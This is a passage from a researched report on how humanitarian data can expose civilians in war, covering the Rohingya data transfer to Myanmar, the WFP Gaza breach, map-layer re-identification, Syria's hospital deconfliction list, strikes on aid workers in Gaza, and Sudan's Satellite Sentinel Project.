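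IASC includes a similar case in its guidance. An armed faction controls part of an imaginary country, holds up aid convoys and demands monthly lists of the people receiving aid. After a data protection impact assessment, the agencies decide to share personal data to keep their access and avoid endangering staff. They agree to notify the people on the lists and to add safeguards against misuse by the faction. The guidance does not explain how these safeguards could work once the faction has the lists. The example is also hard to reconcile with the handbook, under which the risk of persecution can make further use of data incompatible with the original purpose, unless the agencies judge that losing access would lead to more deaths than sharing.

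Since 2025, Israel has required aid organisations to hand over personal data about people connected to their work in Gaza as a condition of operating, according to *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026) by 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group. 7amleh reports that Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières would not comply because they thought it too dangerous for those people to let a warring party hold their data. The requirement has also faced a court challenge.

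### The Rohingya register

In Bangladesh, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, shared refugees' personal data with the government, and the data then reached Myanmar, the country they had fled. More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh after Myanmar's army attacked their villages in 2017. From 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees and issued the cards they needed to get aid.

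Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar at least 830,000 refugees' names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom it would allow to return. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and nearly all said that staff had told them they must register to get aid and had not mentioned sharing the data with Myanmar. Some learned of the transfer only when they heard that Myanmar had cleared them to return, and several went into hiding because they feared being sent back. The refugees' receipts had a box recording whether they agreed to the transfer, but the receipts were in English, which few of them could read.

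UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had explained the purposes of the registration, asked refugees separately whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar, and told them that refusing would not affect their aid.

The transfer to Myanmar is documented, but whether the refugees consented is disputed. Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how many of the 830,000 people understood the consent question, but they do show that the procedure failed for some. The English receipt is also evidence of a weakness in the procedure, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Under the handbook's test, refugees registering for food are unlikely to have expected their details to reach the government whose army had driven them out.

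In this case, Myanmar used personal records to check who could return. Human Rights Watch did not allege that Myanmar used them for targeting.

### The breach of Gaza's food registration data

An agency can also lose control of data without agreeing to share them. In *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Nhando (2026) describes a cyberattack on the World Food Programme (WFP) that exposed information about people in Gaza who had sought food assistance. She dates the attack to early June 2026, but WFP has given an earlier date in its statements.

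Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that, according to a WFP spokesperson, the breach happened on 14 May and affected about 600,000 households. The intruders reached an app that residents use to register for food and cash, which held names, identity numbers, phone numbers and location details, including neighbourhoods. WFP notified residents on Telegram on 31 May. It said it had shut down the platform and strengthened its security, but it has not publicly identified the attackers or explained how they got in. Antoniuk notes that it was unclear whether any of the data had leaked further.

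7amleh criticised WFP for taking 17 days to tell people about the breach. It also cited reports that WFP's own staff had warned of the vulnerability and that WFP had not carried out a risk assessment by the time it notified people. The group measured the delay against a 72-hour benchmark, but in EU law that limit applies to telling the regulator. Organisations must tell the people affected "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high. WFP's immunities place it outside that law, so 7amleh could only call on the agency to order an independent investigation and report the results to its board and donors. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, 2026), a joint statement with other civil society groups, also condemned the attack.

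The data could be reused for targeting. 7amleh warns that someone holding the names, phone numbers and locations could use them to find individuals, but neither 7amleh nor WFP has said that an armed force obtained the data.

In 2022 hackers accessed ICRC data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees and families separated by war, through a flaw in a third-party authentication tool. In December 2026 UNHCR disclosed that a breach of its health information system had exposed data on 660,000 people in at least 11 countries, including sensitive health information on 140,000 of them (Greig 2026, *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*). Encryption and better passwords reduce this risk, but data minimisation is the only sure protection, because hackers cannot steal data that an agency never collected.

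Anyone with the WFP's Gaza file could count the households in each neighbourhood, delete the names and have a rough map of where people had registered. Most of the rules on personal data would not apply to that map, although it would be as useful to a targeting staff as the original file.

### Which duties remain when an output names no one

Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person. The handbook treats information as personal if somebody could reasonably be expected to re-identify the people in it. A damage layer that shows only roofs and damage classes usually falls outside that definition, and so does a population grid with hundreds of people in each square. A grid can become personal data when its squares are small. If one square contains a single farmhouse and a count of four, the neighbours know who those four people are. To prevent re-identification,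 agencies can merge small squares or suppress low counts.

Most of the remaining duties for outputs without personal data depend on whether the agencies grade those outputs as sensitive. The IASC counts data as sensitive if unauthorised disclosure is likely to harm any person or damage an organisation's ability to work. The table compares the duties under the IASC guidance for three of the Velm agency's files.

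| Duty | Household register | Population grid graded sensitive | Damage layer graded not sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a legal basis for processing | Yes | No | No |
| Inform people and let them correct or delete their data | Yes | No | No |
| Define a purpose and limit the data to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the impact | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| Sign an agreement before sharing | Yes | Yes | No |
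| Delete when no longer needed | Yes | Yes | No, but review the grade regularly |

Residents have no individual rights over the grid or the damage layer, and a national regulator would normally have no authority over either. Non-personal data still needs a defined purpose, but IASC does not apply the handbook's detailed test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. If the Velm agency publishes its damage layer, an army that downloads it breaks none of these rules.

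The handbook's scope is narrower than IASC's because it does not deal with data unrelated to individual people. But it advises organisations to extend its protections to such data when leaving it unprotected would put people at risk. In its example, an imaginary organisation publishes aerial images of people fleeing violence and reveals how many there are, and an armed group uses the information to find them and carry out reprisals. The handbook concludes that the organisation should have protected the images and the number, though neither need be personal data. A targeting staff could use a population map in a similar way.

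Agencies set the sensitivity grades together, usually in each country's information sharing protocol. The grade depends on the setting. According to an earlier OCHA draft, described in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Introducing the Working Draft of the OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*, the locations of medical facilities can expose patients and staff to attack in a war but would probably not be sensitive after a natural disaster.

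This flexibility is useful, but it leaves a lot to local judgement. IASC recommends that agencies consult local authorities on the protocol "as appropriate", and in a civil war the local authority may be one of the warring parties. The *Syrian Arab Republic Information Sharing Protocol* (2025), which refers to the IASC guidance, aims to improve data sharing "within and beyond the humanitarian community". A protocol also does not bind a satellite company or a university that publishes its own damage map. Agencies can raise a grade when the fighting changes, but they cannot recall files people have already downloaded.

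### Harmless layers in combination

Map layers that look harmless separately can expose people when combined, which data specialists call the mosaic effect. Suppose Velm's population map shows 60 people in a grid square that had 20 buildings before the war, and the damage map shows 19 of them destroyed. Anyone who has both maps can infer that about 60 people are crowded into the one building still standing. The inference may be wrong, because some families could be in the cellars of the destroyed buildings, but an attacker might act on it anyway.

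A public list of which aid agency works where might show that midwives visit a certain street every Tuesday, and a survey might show that speakers of a minority language have gathered in the same part of town. By adding both to a map, a reader can find a small group of people, work out who they are likely to be and predict when aid workers will be there, even though no layer contains a name.

IASC's example of good practice is a dashboard on which the developer sets access separately for each layer, so that the public sees the non-sensitive layers and selected partners see the rest. This protects a layer that is dangerous by itself, but it doesn't prevent a dangerous combination of public layers unless the agency also assesses them together. Even then, the agency cannot know what an army would add from its phone intercepts or drone footage. The handbook notes that somebody may combine released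 data with their own, and advises agencies to check that aggregate data do not reveal where small at-risk groups are.

An aid agency could use larger grid squares, round its numbers or publish them later, as researchers tracking the war in Sudan have had to consider. Each change makes the map less useful for relief and for officers who consult it to avoid killing civilians.

### Demographically identifiable information and group privacy

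An attacker can shell displaced people without knowing their names. In a chapter of the 2017 book *Group Privacy*, Nathaniel Raymond, of Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, used the term demographically identifiable information (DII) for data that could be used to classify, identify or track people by traits such as ethnicity, religion, health, occupation or location. The people may be named or unnamed, and the data may describe individuals or totals. Raymond argued that rules centred on personal data and individual consent leave aid organisations poorly prepared for harm to whole groups.

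IASC has adopted the term DII, which it defines as data that can be used to identify groups of people by factors such as ethnicity, age, religion or location. But it classes DII as non-personal data, so agencies need an impact assessment or a sharing agreement only if they also grade the data as sensitive. A map of the streets where Velm's minority lives would be DII, yet the agencies could publish it if they graded its sensitivity as low.

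The definition is also so broad that it could cover almost any population map, including one of a town at peace, because location is one of the factors. If agencies kept all DII secret, they would have to stop publishing maps that other relief workers need to decide where to send food. Classifying a map as DII is a better reason to assess it than to withhold it.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, one of the book's editors, has argued that a group can have its own right to privacy. He compares data analysis to fishing with a net, which is meant to catch the whole shoal, so protecting each fish separately misses the danger. Linnet Taylor, another of the editors, has pointed out that analysts can create a group, for example by sorting anonymous phone users by how they move. The people in such a group may never learn that it exists.

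Taylor's point also complicates group privacy, because somebody has to exercise a right. People cannot object to a grouping they have never heard of. Even when people know they belong to a group, they may disagree. The elders of a displaced clan might want a detailed map because it will bring aid, while families hiding deserters might want no map at all. Data protection law can let each person decide about their own records, but nobody can remove one family from a total without changing the total for everyone else.

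It is simpler to put a duty on the agency and leave open who holds the right. IASC does this by asking agencies to involve affected people in impact assessments where feasible. In Velm, staff could show residents the draft map before publishing it and ask what worries them. Residents would probably want to know which armies will see the map, and if anyone can download it, the agency could only answer that any army might.

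## Syria: hospital coordinates shared with the warring parties

Hospitals in northwest Syria gave their locations to the United Nations so that the forces bombing the area would avoid them, but aircraft bombed many of those hospitals anyway. Aid organisations supplied the coordinates on forms, without using AI. The case is still relevant to AI-produced maps and estimates because relief organisations gave their data directly to belligerents, and doctors and diplomats then argued over whether the belligerents had used it to choose targets.

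### How notification worked from 2014

OCHA set up humanitarian notification in Syria, then called deconfliction, at the request of the aid agencies' coordinating team in Damascus. The first exchanges took place in September 2014, when a US-led coalition intervened against ISIS, according to The Century Foundation, a US research institute. Organisations running a clinic or warehouse filled in a form with the site's GPS coordinates and a description, and OCHA suggested attaching a Google Earth screenshot. Organisations sending a convoy had to announce its route, timetable and purpose at least 72 hours ahead.

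The form required the organisation to vouch for its data and to accept that OCHA would share them. OCHA then forwarded the data, exactly as received, to contacts in the coalition and in the Russian and Turkish forces, which had joined the war in 2015 and 2016 respectively. It also sent them to Russia and the United States as chairs of a diplomatic group on Syria. OCHA expected Russia to pass the information on to the Syrian government, so it did not write to the government itself. It sent nothing to armed opposition groups.

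OCHA did not verify the coordinates. According to a UN summary reproduced in Hamza's teaching case, the submitting organisation was solely responsible for their accuracy. OCHA's written guidance did not explain in detail how to establish a site's coordinates or what should happen if a listed site was attacked. In practice, OCHA told the parties about such attacks and asked them to investigate.

Some of the coordinates were wrong. The New York Times examined the list in December 2019 in an investigation that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*. After the reporters asked questions, one relief group checked its entries and found that 14 of its 19 locations were incorrect. A pharmacist had logged them, and OCHA had had the list for eight months without anyone asking for a correction.

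From September 2019 OCHA used a longer procedure:

1. The organisation emails its form to a central address.
2. OCHA plots the coordinates and sends the resulting map back.
3. The organisation confirms that the map is right.
4. OCHA gives the notification a reference number.
5. OCHA sends the information to the coalition, Turkey, Russia and the chairs of the diplomatic group, or only to the parties that the organisation has specified.
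6. OCHA asks the recipients to acknowledge it.
7. The recipients acknowledge it.

The map in the second step lets an organisation check whether its clinic is marked in the right street. But the procedure does not show whether a recipient has put the clinic on a no-strike list, or what else it has done with the location.

### What the UN Board of Inquiry found

On 30 July 2019, ten countries, including Britain, France and the United States, formally complained to the UN Secretary-General that nobody had investigated 14 attacks, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which documents crimes in the war. Two days later he announced a Board of Inquiry. The three-member board had a mandate to investigate seven incidents from April to July 2019, but it set one aside because the hospital was neither on the list nor supported by the UN.

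| Site and date of attack in 2019 | Who had received its details from OCHA | Who the Board thought responsible |
|---|---|---|
| School, Madiq Castle, 28 April | Not on the list | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |
| Rakaya health centre, 3 May | Russia | Syrian government, "highly probable" |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre, 7 May | Russia | Syrian government and its allies, "plausible" |
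| Nayrab refugee camp, 14 May | The coalition and Turkey | Armed opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |
| National hospital, As-Suqylabiyah, 26 May | Not on the list | Not examined |
| Kafr Nobol surgical hospital, 4 July | Russia | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |
| Ariha child protection centre, 28 July | Russia | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |

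Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist armed group, dominated the area. The Board found that OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha months before each was attacked. The Board had no information that fighters used any of the three buildings. Syria's ambassador had written to the Security Council that armed groups had taken over every health facility in Idlib province, but the Board found nothing to support this for Rakaya, where staff were still treating patients.

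The Board worded its findings cautiously because it had limited evidence. UN News (2020) reports that the Syrian government did not answer the Board's requests to visit the sites, so the Board relied on witnesses, documents and satellite images. Even where it thought an attribution highly probable, it said it could not reach a conclusive finding. It did not consider legal responsibility.

Its recommendations dealt mainly with the mechanism. It wanted OCHA to notify the Syrian government directly, involve the armed opposition groups, and ask every recipient for an acknowledgement. It advised listing individual buildings in a refugee camp instead of the whole camp. It also suggested the name "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism", partly because some aid groups had mistaken the old system for a substitute for the law.

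The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy group, objected that this emphasis moved the blame from the attackers to OCHA. Judging by the published summary, the criticism is fair. Better forms could not have helped at Rakaya or Ariha, where the coordinates were correct and Russia had them. The Board did not determine whether Russia had passed the coordinates to the Syrian government, which the Board thought was the most likely attacker at Rakaya.

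The Board examined only a few cases. The New York Times compiled a list of 182 notified sites, using data from five relief groups and public statements by others, and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them (15%), all hospitals or clinics, between April and December 2019. Local journalists and relief groups had recorded at least 69 attacks on listed sites since Russia entered the war in 2015. The full list had 778 entries by late 2018, so the 15% may not hold for the rest.

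### Whether attackers used the list to find hospitals

Mark Lowcock, who headed OCHA, asked in the Security Council on 17 May 2019 why an NGO would want to give him a hospital's location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". A month later he said some aid groups felt that supplying coordinates "effectively paints a target on their backs" (The Moscow Times, 2019). He had also noticed that many listed sites other than hospitals had not been attacked. But he put the accusation as a question, and wrote to Russia to ask how it used the information.

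The Syrian Network for Human Rights, an opposition-linked monitoring group, said the mechanism may have put clinics in more danger by revealing where they were. Mohamad Katoub of the Syrian American Medical Society, an NGO that supports hospitals in the area, told The Independent that local staff believed attackers had used the information. Munzer al-Khalil, who led the health directorate in opposition-held Idlib, said the bombing became more frequent and more precise after the hospitals shared their coordinates.

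Russia denied all of it. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said Russian and Syrian forces attacked only terrorist targets that intelligence had confirmed. In September 2019 he showed photographs of facilities that he said were still intact after the alleged strikes, and argued that fighters could hide in a building they had put on the list, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. He also said that Russian reconnaissance had found 12 false coordinates in July alone, some of them up to 10 kilometres off. The New York Times showed that some of his claims were untrue, but confirmed that at least three relief groups had submitted wrong locations. Russian forces could have found those errors only by comparing the list with their own surveillance.

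The best evidence of deliberate attack comes from another New York Times investigation, published in October 2019. Its reporters obtained recordings of Russian air force radio traffic. In one, a ground controller gives a pilot coordinates that match the Nabad al-Hayat hospital in Hass. The hospital came under attack minutes later, on 5 May 2019. Katoub's record of attacks that spring includes one on a listed hospital in Hass on the same day. The recording is strong evidence that the pilot was aiming at the hospital, but it does not show where the controller got the coordinates.

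An attacker could have got the hospitals' coordinates without the shared list. Hassan Rabea, who managed a large hospital in Idlib city, told the Syrian journalist Maya Abyad that a hospital's location "is no secret", and that colleagues had pointed to Russian satellites and to the surveillance aircraft constantly overhead (Abyad, 2020, in *To share or not to share?*). On 17 February 2020 aircraft hit two hospitals in the town of Daret Ezzeh, both of which had refused to join the list. David Lillie, the director of the Syrian American Medical Society (SAMS), told the Security Council that a third of the facilities hit from the air in the 2019 offensive predated the war, so their locations were already public (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 25 June 2019).

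Errors in the list also help test whether the attackers relied on it. In May 2019 an air strike hit a hospital whose listed coordinates pointed to an unrelated building about 765 metres to the north. In November another hit a health centre whose listed coordinates were some 240 metres off. Attackers using the list alone should have bombed the wrong places, so in these two cases, at least, they must have known the real location from another source or hit the place without aiming at it.

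This argument is weaker for hospitals that were trying to hide. After years of bombing, many had moved into basements and caves and stopped displaying the red crescent. An attacker could learn from the list that an ordinary-looking house had an operating theatre underneath, which might take days to work out by watching ambulance traffic from a surveillance aircraft. Two-thirds of the facilities in Lillie's count were set up during the war, though he did not say how many of those were hidden.

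The timing of strikes is weaker evidence than it seems of whether sharing coordinates led to attacks. SAMS and 11 other organisations shared the coordinates of 60 facilities on 12 March 2018 (Syrian American Medical Society, *SAMS and 11 Other Humanitarian Organizations Share Hospital Coordinates*, 2018). Lillie said that a bunker-busting bomb hit a hospital in Arbin, near Damascus, only days later. But the doctors had agreed to share because attackers had just struck 13 health facilities in the same area within 48 hours. Any hospital there was in extreme danger that month, whether or not its coordinates had been shared.

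The number of attacks on listed sites doesn't show whether attackers used the list unless we also know how many hospitals were not on it. Katoub recorded 25 attacks on medical facilities and staff between 28 April and 28 May 2019, and marked ten of them as hitting listed sites. If 40% of the area's hospitals were on the list, we would expect ten such attacks even if the attackers ignored it. If only 10% were on it, ten would be alarming. Even then, the hospitals that joined may have been the ones that already felt most threatened. Physicians for Human Rights, a US group that verifies attacks on health care, describes one facility that shared its coordinates to build evidence that it was being targeted, and was then attacked twice more.

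Reuse of the list for targeting is therefore alleged but not documented. The evidence shows that Russia had received accurate coordinates for several hospitals and clinics before aircraft or artillery hit them, so it could not credibly claim that it didn't know where they were. It is uncertain whether the Syrian air force had the coordinates, because OCHA's list could have reached it only through Russia. A strike order that cites the list, or testimony from an officer who worked with it, would change the grade. Investigators have had a better chance of finding such records on the Syrian side since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

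### Reasons to share and reasons to stop

A list of coordinates can prevent accidental strikes by an attacker who wants to avoid hospitals. In Yemen, where OCHA had notified the Saudi-led coalition of some 64,000 sites by late 2018, Lowcock called the system "largely effective" in sparing aid operations from accidental harm. According to an OCHA report cited by the Century Foundation, notification ended Israeli strikes on UN facilities in Gaza in the war of 2008–09. Both examples are weak evidence about an attacker who wants to destroy a hospital. Physicians for Human Rights had corroborated 566 attacks on medical facilities in Syria by May 2019 and traced 90% of them to the government or its allies, a pattern that is hard to explain by missing coordinates.

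Many Syrian doctors saw evidence for prosecutions as the only remaining reason to share their hospitals' coordinates. A dated notification shows what a military knew before a strike, which a prosecutor has to prove when alleging a deliberate attack. Relief leaders told the New York Times that their last hope was to use this evidence in trials that might be decades away. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, argued that notification can work if a loud and reliable investigation follows each attack, so that attackers know there will be consequences. No such investigation followed the attacks in Syria.

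Researchers in AI ethics have suggested that agencies submit coordinates, with secure credentials, directly to the AI systems that armies use for surveillance, instead of emailing them. The software would compare each location with satellite images, geotagged photographs and intercepted calls, then confirm to the agency that the military had checked the entry and taken it into account. Such a system might have caught an error of 765 metres within minutes, and it would make it harder for an army to dismiss the list as unreliable. But it would protect hospitals only from a military that wanted to comply. Any other military would receive a verified location, with more supporting detail than the old form gave. The agency would also be supplying a belligerent's intelligence system, and people at checkpoints might not believe that it was only helping the army avoid clinics. The researchers accept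 that agencies would worry about security and neutrality, and that armies would fear false data.

Some organisations decided the risk was too high. In February 2016 Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said it had not given Syria or Russia the locations of some facilities it supported, because medical staff had asked it not to (Irish Examiner's *Syria not given GPS data of medical clinic hit by strike*). In 2019 the Idlib health directorate's media office said it would no longer share coordinates with any regional or international body, according to The New Arab's *Syrian doctors stop sharing Idlib hospital coordinates with UN*. Others stayed on the list. Al-Khalil said many donors refused to fund hospitals that did not join. Rabea's hospital kept sharing even though aircraft had bombed it in 2016, because he thought sharing made little difference.

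Staff who refused to share coordinates had other ways to protect patients. The NGO that supported one of the Daret Ezzeh hospitals monitored walkie-talkie messages, WhatsApp groups and news from the front for early warnings, and reduced the hospital's work or evacuated it as the danger grew. Neither of the two hospitals there had casualties when the bombs fell. One had reduced its work the day before, and staff at the other ran to the basement when they heard the first strike.

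From 2019, OCHA let hospitals choose who received their coordinates, but this was of little use in Idlib. Russia and Syria were bombing the province, so a hospital that feared Russia and left it out would be notifying only forces that were not attacking.

Russia left the system in June 2020, two months after the Board's findings. Nebenzia said opposition groups had abused it and that the UN should give its information to the Syrian authorities (RNZ's *Russia quits UN system aimed at protecting hospitals, aid in Syria* (2020)). In January 2021 the Secretary-General appointed a panel under Egeland to advise on how to strengthen the mechanism and which parties should receive the data. Its report was due that May (United Nations' *Independent Senior Advisory Panel on Humanitarian Deconfliction in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021)).

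### Notification in Gaza

In Gaza since October 2023, the Israeli army has both received the notifications and controlled most movement. Agencies tell Israel where their premises are and need its agreement for many journeys. The main problem has been that accurate information either did not reach the soldiers who fired or did not stop them.

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of the food charity World Central Kitchen within a few minutes, killing seven aid workers. The cars had just left a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, and the charity had coordinated its movements with the military. An Israeli military inquiry, published four days later, found that a drone crew had seen an armed man on one of the aid trucks, and that a commander wrongly assumed that gunmen were travelling in the cars. The crew had not recognised the cars as the charity's, and the logos on their roofs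 did not show up on the drone's camera in the dark. Details of the coordinated plan had not reached the people carrying out the strike. The army called the attack a serious violation of its own procedures, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders.

Australia, which had lost a citizen in the attack, asked Mark Binskin, a former chief of its armed forces, to review the Israeli inquiry. He concluded in August 2024 that the army had not knowingly targeted the charity and that its controls had failed. He also noted that the convoy's armed local guards made the mistake easier. The case is a documented failure to use relief data for its intended purpose, and there is no evidence that the attackers used the notification to find the cars. An AI link between agencies and military surveillance might have helped, since the missing step was inside the army, but officers would still have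 had to stop and check.

The strike was one of several. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch listed eight Israeli attacks on aid convoys and premises in Gaza whose locations agencies had provided to the Israeli authorities. On 19 March 2025 Israeli tank fire hit a UN guesthouse in Deir al-Balah and killed a UN staff member. The UN said the warring parties knew the building's location well. The army at first denied responsibility. It later found that its troops had fired because they suspected an enemy presence and had not identified the building as a UN facility. Four days after the guesthouse was hit, Israeli troops in Rafah killed 15 medics and rescue workers travelling in ambulances and other emergency vehicles. The army initially said the vehicles had approached without coordination or lights, but a video from a dead medic's phone showed them with headlights and emergency lights on.

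After the ceasefire of October 2025, the United States opened a Civil-Military Coordination Center in southern Israel to monitor the truce and help organise aid. Agencies still had to coordinate with the Israeli army before entering areas its troops held. At the end of 2025, Israel said the licences of 37 aid organisations would lapse in January 2026 because they had not met its new registration rules, including a demand for personal data that MSF and others had resisted. An agency that withholds its workers' names to protect them can therefore lose the official status it needs to tell the army where they are.

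## Sudan: satellite analysis published while the fighting went on

A group of American researchers and campaigners published satellite analysis of troop positions and new military roads in Sudan online, where the warring parties could read it as soon as anyone else. The group wanted to warn civilians, but the Sudanese army accused it of helping the rebels. In Syria and Gaza, by contrast, aid agencies gave locations privately to selected armies.

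### Who ran the Satellite Sentinel Project

In October 2010 the actor George Clooney and John Prendergast, a co-founder of the US campaign group the Enough Project, visited Abyei, a district that both northern and southern Sudan claimed. Southern Sudan was about to vote on independence, and the two men feared the vote would restart a civil war that had killed more than two million people. Clooney asked why anyone could look at his house on Google Earth but nobody could watch the border.

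The Satellite Sentinel Project began on 29 December 2010. Clooney and the charity Not On Our Watch contributed about $2 million, according to *Making the World a Witness*, the project's report on its pilot phase. The satellite company DigitalGlobe donated more than 300,000 square kilometres of images. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, a university research centre, employed the analysts, and Nathaniel Raymond, who later moved to Yale, directed operations. UNOSAT led the image analysis until July 2011, when the mandate of the UN mission in Sudan expired. The Enough Project ran the publicity and added its own policy recommendations. The Harvard team produced 28 reports before it left the project in June 2012.

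### How the analysts worked

Raymond told The Record's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan* in 2023 that the early work was entirely manual. Staff and student volunteers plotted the flight directions of bombers with string and markers on a laminated map.

The analysts collected news stories and aid agency reports in English, Arabic and other languages, recorded a time and coordinates for each, and plotted them on the satellite images. They used clusters of reports to decide where to order the next image. They also ordered images of areas that aid workers and peacekeepers could not enter, because they had noticed that forces were often massing there.

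To identify a vehicle, an analyst measured it in the image and compared it with public information about the weapons each side owned. *While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013) explains that because nobody could check on the ground, the team described an object as "consistent" with a specific type of tank, never as "a tank". The team once mistook a herd of longhorn cattle for infantry marching through a mountain pass, until a colleague from a satellite company pointed out the mistake. In November 2011 the Satellite Sentinel Project (2011) corrected a published report that had identified two MiG-29 fighters as a different aircraft.

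Witnesses could sometimes strengthen an identification. After killings in Kadugli in 2011, the project gave witnesses gridded satellite images taken before the events, and each independently marked where they had seen people killed or bodies disposed of.

### From documenting attacks to predicting them

Human rights groups had used satellite images before, mostly to confirm attacks that had already happened. The project could order new images of the same place every few days, so its analysts also saw armies preparing. Near Abyei in early 2011, they saw the Sudanese army build a fuelling station at an airstrip and raised roads that heavy vehicles could use in the rainy season. In March they confirmed that three villages had been burned. They warned that an invasion was coming, and the army seized Abyei town on 21 May.

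People involved in the project have since given different figures for how early the warning came. The pilot report puts it at nearly two months, the head of Harvard's human rights centre said six weeks, and Raymond said in 2023 that the pattern was clear two to three weeks ahead. The prediction was correct whichever figure is right, but the spread suggests the analysts became confident gradually.

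Raymond and colleagues describe this as a move from a "documentation posture", which could support a trial years later, to a "detection posture", which might let people leave before an attack. On 23 September 2011 the project warned that the army was about to attack Kurmuk, a rebel-held town in Blue Nile state. *Clooney's satellites reveal secrets of Sudan's army* (2012), a Guardian report in the Mail & Guardian, called the warning a turning point that gave many people the chance to flee. But the UN refugee agency reported on the day of the warning that an estimated 1,500 refugees had passed through Kurmuk because of air strikes, so people were already leaving. The army took the town on 2 November.

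A wrong prediction could also have killed people. "You could have walked the civilian population right into them," Raymond said of the troops outside Kurmuk. The project had no precedent to follow. In *Humanitarian Uses of Drones and Satellite Imagery Analysis*, Lichtman and Nair (2015) asked when it is right to act on incomplete evidence if the consequences are hard to predict.

The Sudanese army seems to have been reading the reports. Three members of the project's staff wrote in Global Brief's *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (2012) that helicopter gunships left an airbase within three hours of a report showing them there. The government denounced the project twice on the same day. The staff members also wrote that troops camouflaged vehicles soon after the project revealed a position.

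### The reports and the kidnapping of January 2012

By January 2012 the army had been fighting rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North (SPLM-N) in South Kordofan for seven months. On 25 January the project published *Siege*, which showed new and improved roads leading from army positions towards the Kauda Valley, a rebel-held area in the Nuba Mountains. The Enough Project's *Satellite Sentinel Project Press Release* added that tanks, occupied artillery positions and what appeared to be mechanised infantry were visible at an army headquarters in Kadugli, within reach of the valley.

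A second report, the Satellite Sentinel Project's *Chokepoint* (2012), followed on 27 January. It described at least a battalion of troops at Toroge, on the main road refugees used to reach South Sudan, with 80 to 90 tents, artillery, infantry fighting vehicles and apparent tanks.

Late on Saturday 28 January, SPLM-N rebels seized 29 Chinese workers who were building a road in South Kordofan. The rebels attacked the workers' camp, 17 others escaped and one was missing, according to The World's *Chinese workers kidnapped by Sudan rebels in South Kordofan*. The rebels' spokesman instead said they had captured the workers and nine soldiers while destroying a military convoy between the towns of Rashad and Al-Abbasiya, according to Dunya News' *Sudan rebels capture 29 Chinese workers*. The army and the workers' employer both said the rebels had attacked the firm's site. On 7 February the rebels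 handed the 29 workers to the ICRC, and the workers flew to Nairobi. The missing worker had died (The World, 2012).

The kidnapped workers were building a road, and the project had drawn attention to new roads in the same state less than four days earlier. The timing alone does not prove that one led to the other. The pilot report describes both January publications but does not mention the kidnapping, and neither does the 2013 article by Raymond and colleagues. The rebel spokesman and the state governor did not mention the satellite analysis in the remarks The World quoted.

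The rebels also had other ways to learn about the road. Dozens of people were building it near an area where the rebels operated, and the governor said residents had wanted it for decades. Human rights groups already accused the government of using such roads to rush troops to the fighting, according to CounterVortex's *Sudan*, so the rebels had a motive even without the report. If the rebels' own account is true, they may have just met the workers in a convoy. The project published 17 reports between mid-June 2011 and late April 2012, so some rebel attacks would have come within days of a report by chance.

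The kidnappers could therefore have used *Siege*. The best evidence that they did would be testimony from a rebel commander. Whether *Siege* showed the stretch of road near Rashad would also matter, since it mainly covered the Kauda Valley.

### The army's accusation and the project's defence

The Sudanese army had already accused the project of giving the rebels information. ReliefWeb's *Satellite Images Show Artillery Barrage in S. Kordofan* reported the accusation on 27 January, the day before the Chinese workers were kidnapped, so it cannot have been about them. An army spokesman called the project's work "a hostile operation". The army alleged that the rebels used the project's work, but only in general terms, without naming an attack.

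Raymond replied that the project was impartial and followed the Red Cross code of conduct for aid organisations. He said it gave information to neither side, published no GPS coordinates, and showed the army's bases only when they threatened civilians.

His answer explains the project's intentions better than its effects. Anything the project published reached both sides. A rebel who knew that the Toroge base lay across the main road to the border could find it without coordinates, and would learn from the report roughly how many troops and what weapons were there. This may have added little in practice, because Raymond said that fighting had been going on at Toroge for about two days when the image came out, so the rebels already knew about the position. They reportedly retook the town a month later. Even if they had used the report, publishing it would not have counted as direct participation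 in hostilities.

Raymond and colleagues were more critical of the project in 2013, writing that complaints of bias were "not without merit" because the Enough Project and Not On Our Watch openly opposed the Sudanese government. The Harvard team wrote the reports independently, but the Enough Project released them under the shared brand and added its own demands. Clooney was campaigning against the government, and police arrested him in March 2012 at a protest at the Sudanese embassy in Washington. The reports themselves were less one-sided, and some recorded unauthorised southern forces in Abyei and evidence of looting by southern troops at the Heglig oilfield.

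The 2013 article concluded that the evidence did not show that the project had changed the behaviour of armed groups or governments as hoped. The project had drawn public attention, and the International Criminal Court had cited its work. But policymakers had their own classified intelligence, and the analysts could not tell whether their reports added anything to it. *The Myth of ICT's Protective Effect in Mass Atrocity Response* (Sandvik and Raymond, 2017) extended the argument to information technology generally and found little evidence that such monitoring protects people. This weakens the case for publishing sensitive details during a war, because although the danger may be hard to measure, the benefit is too.

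Notley and Webb-Gannon (2016) also discuss the objection that an organisation backed by a US company had decided by itself to watch an African country from space. They reply that human rights groups often act because governments and international bodies will not.

### Delay, withheld locations and private warnings

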